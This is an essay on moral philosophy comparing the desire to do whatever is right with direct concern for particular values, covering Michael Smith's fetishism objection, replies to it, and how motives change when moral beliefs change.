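# Wanting to do whatever is right, caring about particular things, and openness to changing one's values

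## Two ways of wanting to do what is right

A person may want to do what is right in two ways. She may want to do the right thing whatever it turns out to be, much as a newcomer to a country may want to obey its laws before knowing what they are. Or she may care directly about particular things that in fact help make acts right, such as honesty, equality or a friend's welfare. Philosophers call the wish to do right as such *de dicto* moral motivation, from the Latin for "about what is said", and the direct concern *de re*, "about the thing". Michael Smith brought these terms from logic into the study of moral motivation in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he charged that wanting to do right as such is a fetish.

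The two attitudes usually lead to the same conduct, but they can lead to different conduct when someone's moral view changes. The distinction therefore also matters to the dispute over whether a rational agent should resist every change to its values.

### An ambiguity about wanting

The ambiguity is not special to morality. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, found it in the sentence "I want a sloop" (a sloop is a sailing boat with one mast). The speaker may have her eye on a certain boat in the harbour. Or she may want what Quine called "relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. If ∃x means "there is an x such that", the two wishes look like this:

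- *De re* (Quine's word was "relational"): ∃x (x is a sloop, and I wish that I have x).
- *De dicto* (Quine's word was "notional"): I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x).

The formulas differ only in where "there is" stands, which logicians call a difference of scope. When "there is" stands outside the wish, the formula is true only if there is an actual boat that the speaker wants. When it stands inside, she could want a sloop even if nobody had ever built one. She does need the idea of a sloop, though, because it is part of what she wishes for.

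If the boat in the harbour turns out to be a cutter, which carries an extra sail at the front, a buyer who wanted that particular boat may well still want it, but one who wanted a sloop will look elsewhere.

James Dreier's sentence "Kalista desires to do what is right" is a stock example in moral philosophy. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, sets out Dreier's two readings of it. On the *de re* reading, Kalista wants to do each act that is in fact right. She has many separate desires, such as to visit this patient or repay that loan, and none of them need involve the thought that the act is right. On the *de dicto* reading, she has one standing desire, to do whatever is right. Dreier noticed that she could have this desire with no idea of what the right thing is. Carbonell points out that she could also have it while being badly mistaken about what is right. If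 Kalista thinks it right to beat up homeless people, she will want to beat them up.

Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, explains the contrast through right-making features, which are the features of an act that make it right, such as leaving vulnerable people better off. On the *de re* reading, these features motivate Kalista directly, while on the *de dicto* reading, she helps vulnerable people because she wants to do what is right and believes that helping them is right.

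People sometimes want to do the right thing only to escape punishment or to please their mothers. Lerner (2018), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Motivation*, distinguishes such instrumental desires from final ones. A desire is instrumental if the person has it only because she wants something else and believes that satisfying the desire would cause that other thing, amount to it or be a sign of it. A final desire does not rest wholly on such reasons. The dispute over *de dicto* motivation concerns people who have a final desire to do what is right.

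### What the desire is a desire for

Wanting to do what is right differs from wanting to do what one believes is right, and Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, complains that Smith slides between the two. Suppose a woman votes for the libertarians, changes her fundamental values, and then votes for the social democrats, each time out of conviction. Both times, she wanted to do something that she believed was right. But if the two votes are incompatible, at most one was for what is in fact right. So "she wants to do what is right", read *de re*, is true of her throughout only if "what is right" means "what she believes is right".

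The *de dicto* desire to do what is right also differs from a desire to act on one's own moral beliefs. Someone who wanted only to act on his beliefs could succeed whatever they were. If he wants to do what is right and his beliefs are false, he can follow them faithfully and still fail, and he may never find out.

Lillehammer's other clarification concerns how much the *de dicto* desire covers. It might be this modest wish:

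- She wants that: there is some right act, and she does it.

A single good deed would satisfy that wish. It could not explain why a person's conduct keeps pace with her moral judgements from one case to the next, and Lillehammer sees nothing in it to justify a charge of fetishism. The desire that philosophers argue about is universal:

- She wants that: if any act is right, she does it.

("Right" has to mean something like "required" in this formula, because nobody could perform every act that is merely permissible.) Smith's target, as Lillehammer reconstructs it, is a person who has this universal desire and no other basic moral desire, so she wants to keep a promise or save a life only as a way of doing right.

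Moral philosophers use "*de re*" more loosely than logicians do. Strictly, a *de re* desire is a desire for a particular thing, such as this boat or this act, whatever the reason for wanting it. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives honest change only because a good reputation brings in business, meets the strict definition because he wants to do something that is in fact right. But philosophers who praise *de re* motivation mean direct concern for what makes acts right, which he lacks. Such concern is often for a general kind of thing, such as fairness, rather than a particular thing. Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, borrows a third reading from linguistics for desires of this sort.

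Usage also varies on whether the object of concern must really be right or good. Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, reserves "*de re* moral motivation" for cases where it is, and notes that Smith sometimes seems to apply the term whenever the person merely believes it is. Aboodi's usage is clearer, but it has the odd result that whether a person has *de re* moral motivation depends partly on what morality requires, not only on her state of mind.

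### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben both work for equality at a charity that tries to narrow the gap between the rich and poor districts of their city. They put in the same hours, and a colleague could sit beside them for a year without noticing any difference in what they care about.

Ana cares about equality itself. It troubles her that some people have so much less than others, and she has not thought much about whether morality requires her to do anything about it. She resembles a person in Aboodi's paper who is indifferent to morality as such but wants to promote equality for its own sake. As long as morality calls for promoting equality, such a person wants to do what is right *de re* but not *de dicto*.

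Ben wants to do what is right. He also believes that equality is valuable in itself and not just for its effects. So he works for equality.

A desire or value is derived if the person holds it because of a more basic one, and underived otherwise. Ana's desire for equality is underived, but Ben's is derived from his desire to do right and his belief that promoting equality is part of doing right.

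Moral beliefs can also be derived or underived. In Aboodi's example, someone who thinks we should respect human rights only because doing so promotes happiness has a derived belief. Someone who finds it obvious that we should respect them, and has never asked whether this principle is based on another, has an underived belief. If she has considered the question and thinks the principle isn't based on another, her belief is also what Aboodi calls fundamental. These terms describe how the believer sees her belief, not whether it is justified.

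Ben's belief in equality is underived in this sense, although his desire for equality is derived. He thinks equality matters in itself, not because it serves some further value, and that is why a man who wants to do right would work for it.

One can tell an Ana from a Ben by asking what each would do on learning that something else was right. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this test in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought on whether people in the far future are likely to aim at what is good. They write about what is best, while the older literature writes about what is right, but the same idea applies. In their example, Alice does something she believes is best. If she would carry on after learning that something else was best, because she wants to help the poor or support a friend, she is doing good *de re*. If she would change course, she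 is motivated at least partly by wanting to do what is best. That motive might also lead her to try to work out what is best in the first place.

Suppose Ana and Ben come to accept that the gap between people does not matter in itself, and that what matters is for everyone to have enough. The charity has to choose between a project that would narrow the gap and one that would lift the poorest families to a decent standard of living but bring even larger gains to the rich districts. Unless his will is weak, Ben switches to the second project. Ana's concern for equality gives her no reason to switch, and if it is her only relevant concern, she will keep trying to narrow the gap.

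The test is good evidence but does not settle every case. Ana might also care directly about families who go without, and then she might switch for their sake, without thinking about doing right as such. Ana and Ben are deliberately simple examples, and many real people presumably have some of each attitude.

### From judging to wanting

What Ana would do also depends on how moral judgement relates to motivation, which philosophers disagree about. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, defines internalism as the view that, necessarily and as a matter of meaning, anyone who judges an act right has at least some motivation to do it. On Smith's weaker version, a person who judges an act right either is motivated to do it or is practically irrational, for example through weakness of will. Externalists deny that there is any such necessary link. They can agree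 that moral judgements often motivate people, but they think this depends on something further about the person, such as what else she wants. In Forethought's example, an externalist holds that you could sincerely come to believe that stealing is wrong and be no more averse to stealing than before.

The dispute grows out of a puzzle that Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates as three claims that seem inconsistent. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact. The second is that people who judge an act right have, other things being equal, some motivation to do it. The third is that motivation requires both a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. If a moral judgement is just a belief, it is hard to see where the desire comes from. Externalists answer that it comes from elsewhere in the person's psychology, and give up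 the idea that judgement guarantees motivation.

Ben fits the externalist's picture well, because his judgement that equality matters would not move him if he did not also want to do what is right. On Smith's internalism, a rational person needs no such extra desire. On this view, Ana too would have some motivation to help the poorest families once she judged that the charity should put them first, unless she was being irrational. So an internalist and an externalist can agree on everything Ana wants today and still make different predictions about what she will want if she changes her mind. Internalism and externalism are views about what follows from a moral judgement, whereas "*de dicto*" and "*de re*" describe what a person wants, so neither view is a thesis about one of these kinds of desire.

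### Three kinds of change

"A change of mind" can mean several things, and Ana and Ben respond differently to each.

The simplest is learning a new fact. Strandberg describes a woman who thinks it right to give nothing to the beggars in the town centre, because she expects them to spend the money on drugs. When she learns that they will not, she starts to give. She believed throughout that helping people in need makes an act right, and she wanted to help them. She was wrong only about which acts would help. Ana and Ben respond to facts of this sort in the same way. If a study shows that the charity's favourite scheme widens the gap between districts, both of them will want to drop it.

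By contrast, a person can revise an underived moral belief without learning any new non-moral facts. In another version of Strandberg's story, the woman changes her view of what makes acts right. She used to think that the important thing was to help people become able to look after themselves, and now she thinks it is to help people in need. A moral question can also stay open when the non-moral facts are known. In Lerner's example, Delilah owns a factory farm and knows everything about what happens there and about its effects on the economy and the environment, yet she has no settled view on whether it is wrong to run one. If she works out an answer, she will have learned something different in kind from the facts she already knew.

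The argument that what matters is for everyone to have enough called for a revision of this second sort, which affects the two colleagues differently. Ben loses only his derived desire for equality and keeps his final desire to do what is right. If Ana stopped caring about equality, she would lose something she had cared about for its own sake.

Finally, a person's motives can change even though she has no reason to change them. Lillehammer imagines a wife whose affection for her husband has temporarily lapsed when she meets a charming stranger at a party. She still judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but she is indifferent to those feelings, even though she has not discovered that they matter less. Similarly, Ana might stop caring about equality after an illness or months of overwork, though nothing she has learned counts against it. A drug or surgery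 might cause the same change more quickly.

The difference between being given reasons and simply being altered is not always clear. Lillehammer also mentions a man who placed little value on human life until he saw the horrors of war, and a pupil who comes to love her country because her school instilled its values in her. The man may have understood something about suffering for the first time, or the war may just have changed him, and he might not be able to tell which.

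Ben is also open to this kind of change, but his desire to do right might be what fades instead. An externalist would then expect Ben to believe as firmly as ever that equality is valuable, and to still be able to give all his old arguments for it, but to no longer feel any motivation to go to work. Smith would say that Ben had become practically irrational.

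## The objection that caring about rightness itself is a fetish

Michael Smith would find something wrong with Ben, even though Ben's readiness to follow a better argument looks like a virtue. Ben works for the poor districts because he wants to do what is right. If that is his only moral motive, he does not care about equality or the people who live in those districts for their own sake. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith calls this kind of motivation a "fetish or moral vice".

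Smith wanted to refute externalism, not to give advice about good character. He tried to show that externalists have to portray good people as fetishists. This works only if people who act from a desire to do right are obviously fetishists, so most replies describe someone who acts from that desire and seems no worse a person for it.

### The argument against externalism

Smith begins by observing that when good and strong-willed people change their moral judgements, their motives reliably change to match. In his example, you think you should vote for the libertarians in an election, and you want to, but then a friend persuades you that you should vote for the social democrats. In Zhang's retelling, the friend might convince you that the social democrats would do more for the values you already hold, or that the libertarians have misunderstood those values. Smith also has in mind cases where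 your most fundamental values change. In each case, if you are good and strong-willed, you will now want to vote for the social democrats. Smith later explained that by "good and strong-willed" he meant only that a person's motives reliably match her moral judgements and that she has no weakness of will or anything similar.

Smith then asks what explains the match:

1. When good and strong-willed people change their moral judgements, their motives reliably change too.
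2. Internalists can explain this by the judgement itself. On their view, a rational person who judges that she should vote for the social democrats will come to want to do so, without help from any other desire.
3. Externalists cannot say this, because they think a moral judgement might leave a rational person cold. They need a desire that she had before the conversation.
4. That desire cannot be a direct desire for what she took to be right, because what she took to be right was voting for the libertarians.
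5. So it must be a *de dicto* desire to do whatever is right.
6. But good people care directly about such things as honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends. To care only about doing right is a fetish.
7. So externalists are wrong about what good people are like, and externalism is false.

Critics have attacked several of these steps. Lillehammer thinks externalists don't have to explain the match, because they can say that we don't call people good and strong-willed unless their motives follow their judgements. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) summarises a related objection Alexander Miller made in 1996, that the internalist's explanation gives internalists no advantage if it only restates internalism. Other externalists deny that the extra desire has to be *de dicto*. If any of these objections succeeds, externalism survives, but whether Ben is a fetishist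 still depends on step 6.

Smith supports step 6 by appealing to common sense. He thinks we all recognise that good people care directly about things such as "the weal and woe of their children and friends" and people getting what they deserve. Carbonell illustrates the worry with a person who used to think littering was permissible and now thinks it is wrong. If she stops only because she wants to do the right thing, she is concerned about littering only because it falls under the description "morally wrong", not because she cares about the litter or what it does to the environment.

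Thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, stands by much of the earlier book but grants that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. His concession is about how to analyse moral concepts, not about fetishism. Still, the fetishism argument relies on a common-sense judgment that everyone is supposed to share, so it is weaker if common sense varies.

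### The man who saves his wife

Smith explains the fault with a phrase from Bernard Williams. Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. She would hope that the thought that it is his wife is enough to move him. If he also needs the thought that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife, he has "one thought too many". Smith believes that externalists attribute such an extra thought to the good person. In his view, a good person cares directly about the things she thinks right, just as a good lover cares directly about the person he loves. A man who saves his wife only because he wants to do right seems to care about her indirectly, through his concern for morality.

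Williams's case differs from Smith's in two ways. Carbonell points out that Williams's man has two thoughts, whereas the person Smith describes has only one, the thought of doing right. If that is already one too many, good people should apparently have no thoughts at all. Williams's man also hasn't changed his mind about anything, whereas Smith set out to explain changes of conviction. A thought that is out of place in an easy decision might be appropriate when someone is giving up a conviction she has held for years.

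Carbonell also doubts Williams's verdict on his own case. Perhaps the wife wants her husband to stop thinking only because she is drowning and wants him to hurry. And if he could reach her only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he certainly ought to ask whether he may save her. His wife wants his care for her not to depend on something else, but she can also want him to reflect before he acts on it.

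Smith's word "fetish" runs together three complaints about people like Ben:

- All their moral concern comes from a single desire.
- That desire alienates them from the people they help.
- Rightness is not worth caring about for its own sake.

Someone can avoid one of these criticisms and still be open to the others. A husband who loves his wife and also wants to do right does not draw all his concern from one source. But he could still have one thought too many when she is drowning, and he could still give some of his concern to something that doesn't deserve it.

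### A single source of concern

The complaint that a good person's concerns should not all come from one desire clearly has some merit. Carbonell compares morality with convention. If Americans had to start driving on the left tomorrow, they would do so, and nobody would expect them to see anything good in the left side itself. But if the new rule confused a driver and she hit an animal, we would expect her to care about the animal, and it would be a failing if she treated its injury the way she treats the rule of the road.

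Externalists mostly agree, but reply that they never said good people have only one moral desire. Zhang discusses David Copp's 1995 example of Dena, a good person who cares directly about the well-being, fair treatment and mental health of her friends and family. Copp sees no reason to think less of her if she acquires a desire to do whatever is right and keeps all her other concerns. In *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997), Copp repeats the point while criticising Smith's book. He also argues that Smith fails to show that people are practically irrational when they lack any motivation to do what they think morality requires.

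Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999) gives a similar answer. She argues that externalists need only claim that a good person is motivated partly by a desire to be moral, while also being considerate, compassionate, kind, loyal and honest. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* also argues that a virtuous person can want to do whatever turns out to be right while caring directly about justice. The paper leaves open whether there is a problem with wanting to do whatever turns out to be right, but if there is, it isn't that externalists have to give the virtuous person one thought too many.

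Dena's case does not quite answer Smith's objection, however. Suppose she becomes convinced that she has duties to people she has never thought about, and nothing she already cares about gives her a motive to help them. At first, her only motive will be the desire to do right, so in that part of her life she is just like the person Smith describes.

Lillehammer describes such a case. A man who has always believed that morality requires little of anyone comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything he has, perhaps even his life. At first he has no direct desire to do this, but he has a standing desire to do what is right, so he makes the sacrifice. Lillehammer allows that it might be admirable if the man later came to care directly about what he was doing. But it is far from obvious that he is a fetishist in the meantime. Lillehammer also notes that Smith relies on the example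 of the man and his wife, in which the man has not changed his values. We can learn little from our reaction to him about someone who has just changed his values.

Svavarsdóttir adds that a derived concern need not stay derived. A person may take up a cause because she thinks it morally valuable and later pursue it for its own sake, even if her desire to be moral no longer has anything to do with it. Svavarsdóttir says she would hesitate to hold up as an ideal anyone for whom this never happened. Carbonell goes further and thinks it must happen in the morally best people.

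The complaint about a single source is therefore sound when it concerns a person who has no other moral motive and never acquires one, but his fault is that he lacks those other motives. Adding a desire to do right to Dena's other concerns takes nothing away from them, so the complaint gives no reason to think the desire itself is a fault. The story so far does not settle whether Ben has any direct concerns. If it also upsets him to see families going without, he is in much the same position as Dena.

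### Distance from other people

Dena's friends might still feel uneasy if she is kind to them partly because kindness is right, since perhaps that takes something away from the kindness. Jonas Olson (2002) replies that motives often overlap. He calls an act overdetermined when a person has more than one motive and each would have been enough to make her do it, and he thinks such cases are "quite common". Carbonell applies this to the husband at the water's edge. His love for his wife might have been enough to make him jump in, and he might have consulted a principle only out of scruple. In that case, the thought of the principle did not replace the thought of his wife. She would have good reason to mind if, despite his love, he would not have jumped until he had checked that a principle permitted it, but most people who want to do right are not like that.

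Sometimes the affection is missing altogether. Lillehammer imagines a wife at a party who feels nothing for her husband at the moment, but goes home without having an affair because she wants to do what is right. He compares her desire to an internalised norm that keeps her from temptation. In Olson's example, you invite a self-absorbed friend to a party because it would be wrong to make him very sad by leaving him out, even though you don't mind whether he is hurt. Olson calls the *de dicto* desire to do what is right a "safety device" for occasions when direct concern is insufficient.

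In both stories, the people are already distant from each other before the desire to do right has any effect. The husband could reasonably complain that his wife has stopped caring about him, but hardly that she then stayed faithful out of a wish to do right. That wish did not cause her indifference, and without it she would have had the affair. Even so, staying faithful for this reason is second best, and the party guest would presumably be hurt to learn why he was invited.

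Olson thinks that a paragon of goodness would never need the safety device, because her direct concerns would always be strong enough. Carbonell doubts that anyone is like this, even saints. She imagines a saint who decides that a group of troubled, openly hostile teenagers need her help. The saint doesn't care about them yet, but she can help them because it is right, and come to care about them later.

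Lillehammer also describes a father who discovers that his son is a murderer. If the father goes to the police, his son will be executed, and if he does not, nobody will ever find out. He judges that going is right, and he goes. Lillehammer asks why goodness should require a father to have an underived desire to send his son to his death. It might be to the father's credit that he goes only because he wants to do what is right.

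This example does less damage to Smith's argument than the tempted wife does. Smith expects good people to care directly about whatever makes an act right, and the son's death is not what makes the father's act right. If the act is right, that may be because of what the victim is owed, or because the son might kill again. A father could care directly about those things, dread the outcome and still go to the police. So the case does not show that a good father has to rely on a *de dicto* desire, but it does show that a father who relied on one would not be cold or inhuman for doing so, which is enough to cast doubt on Smith's appeal to common sense.

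Bosco makes a similar adjustment to Smith's own example. Her voter, Sean, comes to judge that he should vote for the social democrats, although the libertarians would be better for his finances. He votes for the social democrats because he decides that doing what is right matters more than his money. It would be strange to call him vicious, and Bosco adds that he isn't weak-willed either, since he has overcome a temptation.

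The complaint about alienation therefore applies only to people who don't feel affection until they judge it morally permitted, or who never develop any. It is no reason to object to a desire to do right that works alongside affection or motivates people when affection fails.

### Whether rightness deserves concern

A critic of Dena has to argue that rightness is the wrong thing to care about, even a little and even alongside other good concerns. Susan Wolf came close to arguing this in her well-known 1982 paper on moral saints, people whose every action is as morally good as possible. She wrote that "morality itself does not seem to be a suitable object of passion", although she thought a particular moral goal might be.

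Carbonell suspects that this unease has to do with the people who come to mind. Someone who announces that he is on a moral mission is often a fanatic with badly mistaken beliefs, or cares more about his moral image than about doing any good. Such people may well be more likely than others to want to do right as such, but it does not follow that this desire made them that way. Carbonell also objects that she is defending a concern for morality, not the obsession with it that Wolf describes.

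Svavarsdóttir draws the same distinction by describing a real moral fetishist, who holds himself and everyone else to very rigorous standards and refuses to consider what those standards are based on. Sceptical questions frighten him, and he treats "Why be moral?" as irreverent. Wanting to do right does not make anyone behave like this. If anything, a person who wants to do whatever is right, and not merely whatever she now thinks is right, has a motive to ask such questions.

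R. Jay Wallace (2001) wrote in a commentary that Svavarsdóttir had made "a powerful case" against internalism. But he later gave a definition of a fetish that Zhang uses to revive Smith's charge. On this definition, people have a fetish if they invest interest and attention in something that is not intrinsically worthy of it. Zhang's example is Bob, who collects expensive shoes, treats them almost as companions, and has an erotic interest in them. He has a shoe fetish because shoes don't merit that kind of attachment, however many other interests he has. Similarly, if rightness does not merit concern, Dena's love for her friends cannot excuse her concern for it.

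Zhang then argues that rightness does not merit concern. The argument uses a principle that Christine Korsgaard and Philip Stratton-Lake have defended: a good person's reasons for doing an act are the same as the reasons why the act is right. A kind person helps a stranger because he needs help, and his need is also what makes helping him right. If she also helped because it was right to help, the principle would imply that the act's rightness was part of what made it right. But an act is right because it saves a life, for example, or harms nobody, not because it is right. Zhang concludes that rightness is not itself a reason for doing anything, and that a person who cares about it for its own sake cares about something that isn't worthwhile.

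A fetish can be harmless, as Bob's probably is, so Zhang also has to explain why this one is bad. Zhang argues that morality governs many of our other projects and our dealings with other people. If everyone in a society wanted to do right as such, they would put enormous emotional energy into something that did not merit it, and nobody could say why they should.

#### Passing the buck

Much of this debate depends on whether the rightness of an act can be a reason to do it. Philosophers who deny this hold a *buck-passing* account of rightness. The name comes from T. M. Scanlon's account of value. Scanlon holds that if a discovery is valuable because it shows how cancer cells develop, the reasons to publicise it are facts about the discovery, such as that it could save lives, rather than its value. On his account, to call the discovery valuable is to say that there are such facts. Jonathan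 Dancy holds a similar view of rightness. He treats the judgement that an act is right as a verdict on how the reasons for and against it balance, and thinks it would be incoherent to count that verdict as a further reason.

Carbonell compares this kind of verdict to a blood test. The laboratory marks a sample "positive" to tell the doctor that it contains certain antibodies. The antibodies are a reason to start treatment, and the word "positive" does not add a further reason.

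Smith's own theory is close to buck-passing, at least about what is desirable. He thinks our reasons for action are the natural features that make states of the world desirable, and he compares his theory with Scanlon's. Both explain desirability in terms of desire. On Scanlon's theory, something is desirable if there is a reason to desire it, and on Smith's, if a desire for it is immune to reasoned criticism.

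Carbonell prefers accounts on which rightness and wrongness do more than sum up other reasons. In one comparison, she likens them to a course grade. A teacher may give later essays more weight than earlier ones because she thinks they better show what a student has learned. The final B+ then gives her a reason, which none of the separate marks gave her, to think well of the student's work as a whole. The comparison is not decisive, because a buck-passer, who thinks rightness only sums up other reasons, can reply that the weights only reflect how strong each of the original reasons was.

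Stephen Darwall's account of wrongness is a more serious challenge to Zhang. For Darwall, calling an act wrong means that we are accountable to others for not doing it, so they can legitimately demand that we refrain. The harm an act would do may make it wrong, but the fact that others can demand that we refrain is a further reason not to do it. If Darwall is right, and something similar is true of morally required acts, then an act's rightness can give a good person a reason to do it without being one of the things that make it right, and Zhang's argument fails.

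Scanlon's view of wrongness lies between these. He describes a guard whose client has good reason to fear an attack. The guard sees a thug about to injure somebody else, but helping would leave the client exposed. It might not be wrong for him to stay where he is. When the guard asks what would be wrong, he is working out which considerations to count as reasons and how to think about them, rather than looking for a third consideration alongside the danger to his client and the danger to the stranger. So the idea of wrongness plays an important part in his decision, although it does not add a reason of the ordinary kind. Scanlon also gives wrongness a role when we are tempted, since we need to know, for instance, why having made a promise should count while the fun of breaking it should not.

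Even if buck-passing is correct, it does not by itself establish Zhang's conclusion. If rightness sums up the reasons there are, a person who wants to do what is right wants to do what those reasons support, and that does not seem much like a fetish for shoes. Similarly, a doctor who wants to treat every patient who tests positive is not obsessed with test results. Zhang could answer that the doctor cares about the results only because she cares about the disease, while the dispute concerns people who care about rightness for its own sake. This is a fair reply, but it shifts the dispute to whether it is reasonable to care in general about whatever really matters before knowing what that is.

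Lerner argues that a final desire to do what is right can be rational. He counts a motive as rational if the person possesses a good reason of the right kind for having it and that reason sustains it. Someone like Delilah, the factory farmer, can rationally choose to investigate whether her business is wrong. Lerner holds that the motive behind her choice, a final desire to do what is right, must then be rational too. A critic could grant that her inquiry is rational but doubt that this desire motivated it.

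Bosco tries a comparison with health. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy, and she trusts doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Nobody would call this a fetish. It would be odder if she were devoted to spirulina for its own sake. Caring directly about what makes food healthy would also be very hard. Leafy vegetables rich in vitamin K are healthy for most people but not for someone taking the blood thinner warfarin, so Haley would need a direct desire for foods that are high in vitamin K when she is not on warfarin.

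Bosco's analogy with healthy food shows that there is nothing generally wrong with wanting whatever satisfies a certain description. It is less convincing as a defence of wanting to do right. Healthy food promotes health, and nearly everyone agrees that health is worth caring about, but Zhang denies that rightness is. The analogy therefore works only if rightness is more like health than like the word "positive" on a laboratory form, and buck-passers dispute that it is.

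So the complaint that rightness is an unworthy thing to care about is the only one of the three that applies even to people who also care directly about particular things. It succeeds only if two unsettled claims are true: that rightness is no more than a summary of other reasons, and that it is a mistake to care in a general way about acting as those reasons require.

### Praise for acting from duty

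Philosophers have also used the charge of fetishism in a debate about *moral worth*, which an act has if the person who does it deserves praise for it. Kant held that an act has moral worth if the person does it from duty, because it is right. Philosophers now call this the *de dicto* account. On the *de re* account, a person deserves praise if she acts for the reasons that make the act right. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes he is doing wrong. He does not act from a desire to do what is right, but many readers think he deserves praise.

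Nomy Arpaly (2002) defends the *de re* account. As Bosco explains, Arpaly's worry about acting from duty is that people can have terrible principles, and they deserve no credit for being faithful to them. Lillehammer raises a similar worry about Smith's internalism, which implies that someone who came to believe that morality required drowning disabled babies at birth would be irrational if she felt no motivation to do it. Lillehammer finds this hard to accept. He suggests that following one's moral judgements no matter what they are is another kind of moral fetish, in which case Smith's own view is open to the charge of fetishism.

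Those who side with Kant reply that direct concern can lead to the right act by luck. A person who acts only from sympathy will help both when helping is right and when it is wrong. Someone who wants to do what is right at least aims at that, although she could still act wrongly because of a false belief about what is right. The two views may be compatible, since Huck could deserve praise for his concern for Jim while someone else deserves it for doing her duty without such concern.

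The *de re* account is now the more popular of the two, partly because of the charge of fetishism. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, considers four possible meanings of the charge and argues that none of them applies to the *de dicto* account. Lerm (2025), in *The de dicto account of moral worth*, surveyed more than a hundred people who varied in age, race, gender and familiarity with philosophy. This was the first empirical test of these intuitions, and it found more support for the *de dicto* account than philosophers had assumed. A survey cannot show which account is true, but Smith's charge appeals to common sense, so it matters if many people do not share his reaction.

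According to a 2026 argument, the fetishism charge also applies to the view of those who make it. Suppose wanting to do whatever is right is a fetish because it attaches a person to a description and not to the particular act in front of her. Then wanting to do whatever saves a life is also a fetish, because any other act that saved a life would suit her just as well. The same would be true of other desires for right-making features, so defenders of the *de re* account could no longer use the charge against their opponents. Buck-passing could not explain what is wrong with this kind of fetish either, since a person who responds to right-making features is already responding to the real reasons.

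A defender of direct concern can answer that someone who pulls a child out of a pond is usually thinking about the child, not about the features of her act. The act is worth doing because it would save the child's life, so a good person would care about the child's life, but she need not care about life-saving acts as such.

This answer does not help Ana. She cares about reducing inequality wherever she finds it, and she would be just as pleased with any other scheme that narrowed the gap by the same amount. If a concern is a fetish whenever it attaches to a general description, then Ana has a fetish as much as Ben does, and so does nearly everyone who supports a cause. More plausibly, there is nothing wrong with caring about something general. In that case, Ben's critics cannot object that his concern is too abstract, and have to show that rightness, unlike equality, is not worth caring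 about.

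## How motives follow when a moral belief changes

Once Ana and Ben accept that equality has no value in itself, and that what matters is for everyone to have enough, each needs to gain a motive to help the poorest families even where this widens the gap, and to lose the motive to narrow it. Either change can happen without the other. The debate that began with Smith's voter is mostly about how people gain new motives, but old motives that persist can cause at least as much trouble.

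### Four responses to the same argument

Both adjustments are easy for Ben if his only moral motive is the desire to do what is right, because that desire produced his old motive and will produce the new one. Strandberg suggests that such a desire can stay in the background of a person's deliberation, so Ben's conscious thoughts might all be about rents and school meals.

Ben's case is harder if he has worked at the charity for ten years. Svavarsdóttir observed that a desire that at first derives from wanting to be moral can become independent of it. By now Ben may hate the gap between the districts regardless of what he thinks morality requires. If so, he has become more like Ana, and the argument will leave him with a desire that his moral beliefs no longer support.

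Smith later turned this into an objection, which Sergio Tenenbaum quotes in *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*. If only the desire to do right keeps people's motives in line with their judgements, Smith argues, good people will avoid caring directly about their families and friends, because that concern would remain even if they changed their minds about what was right. Externalists therefore seem unable to say that good people both love their friends and have motives that reliably follow their judgements.

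Ana has the opposite problem, because if externalism is true and she cares only about equality, her new belief doesn't change her motives. Externalists don't have to call this irrational.

Strandberg thinks people who change their moral view usually already have some desire that fits the new one. A person who gives up egoism for a more altruistic outlook, for example, was probably disposed to help people in need before she changed her mind. The woman who begins giving to beggars may likewise have wanted to help people in need even when she thought self-reliance was what mattered. If Ana has always been upset to see families going without, she too has a desire that can motivate her to act on her new view.

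But if the woman wanted to help people in need all along, why did she not want to give to the beggars before? Strandberg answers that the woman's new view leads her to consider which acts help people in need, and she realises that giving to beggars is one of them. This plausibly explains how she gains a motive. It does not explain why her old concern should weaken, and Ana's concern for equality may be the stronger of the two. Strandberg also accepts that externalists may need a *de dicto* desire to explain cases where a person had no earlier desire for what she now values.

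Internalists expect Ana's new judgement to move her by itself if she is rational. Zhang (2021) explains Smith's account of how this works in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, has no physical or psychological disturbance, and has coherent, unified desires. Her disposition towards coherence can both create and destroy desires. Zhang imagines someone who wants to take the bus to work, the train to nearby cities and a plane abroad. These desires make more sense together if she adds a general desire to travel in the cheapest and most convenient way, which may then remove any particular desire that does not fit. Ana's desire to narrow the gap would be the one that no longer fits.

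Smith's internalism offers an account of both adjustments, but only the first follows from his basic requirement that a rational person have some motivation to do what she judges right. Ana would meet that requirement if she felt a slight concern for the poorest families while remaining devoted to equality. Whether she must also make the second adjustment depends on how much coherence rationality demands, and real people are not fully rational.

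On Wallace's version of internalism, Ana is irrational only if she also accepts that moral conclusions give her reasons to act. Someone who grants that an act is morally required, but denies that this counts in favour of doing it, may be mistaken without being irrational. Even if rationality requires Ana to have the new motive, something still has to supply it. Svavarsdóttir, in a reply to Wallace, argues that a desire to be moral could supply it, in which case rational people ought to have that desire, although it is a contingent fact that anyone does.

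Whether judgements have direct power over motives is partly an empirical question. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* offers an evolutionary argument that they do. If motives that followed judgements helped our ancestors to plan and cooperate, evolution is more likely to have produced a direct link between the two, since a direct link would be more reliable than the alternatives. This supports the internalist's picture of how Ana gains a motive, but it gives little guidance about how quickly she would lose a lifelong concern.

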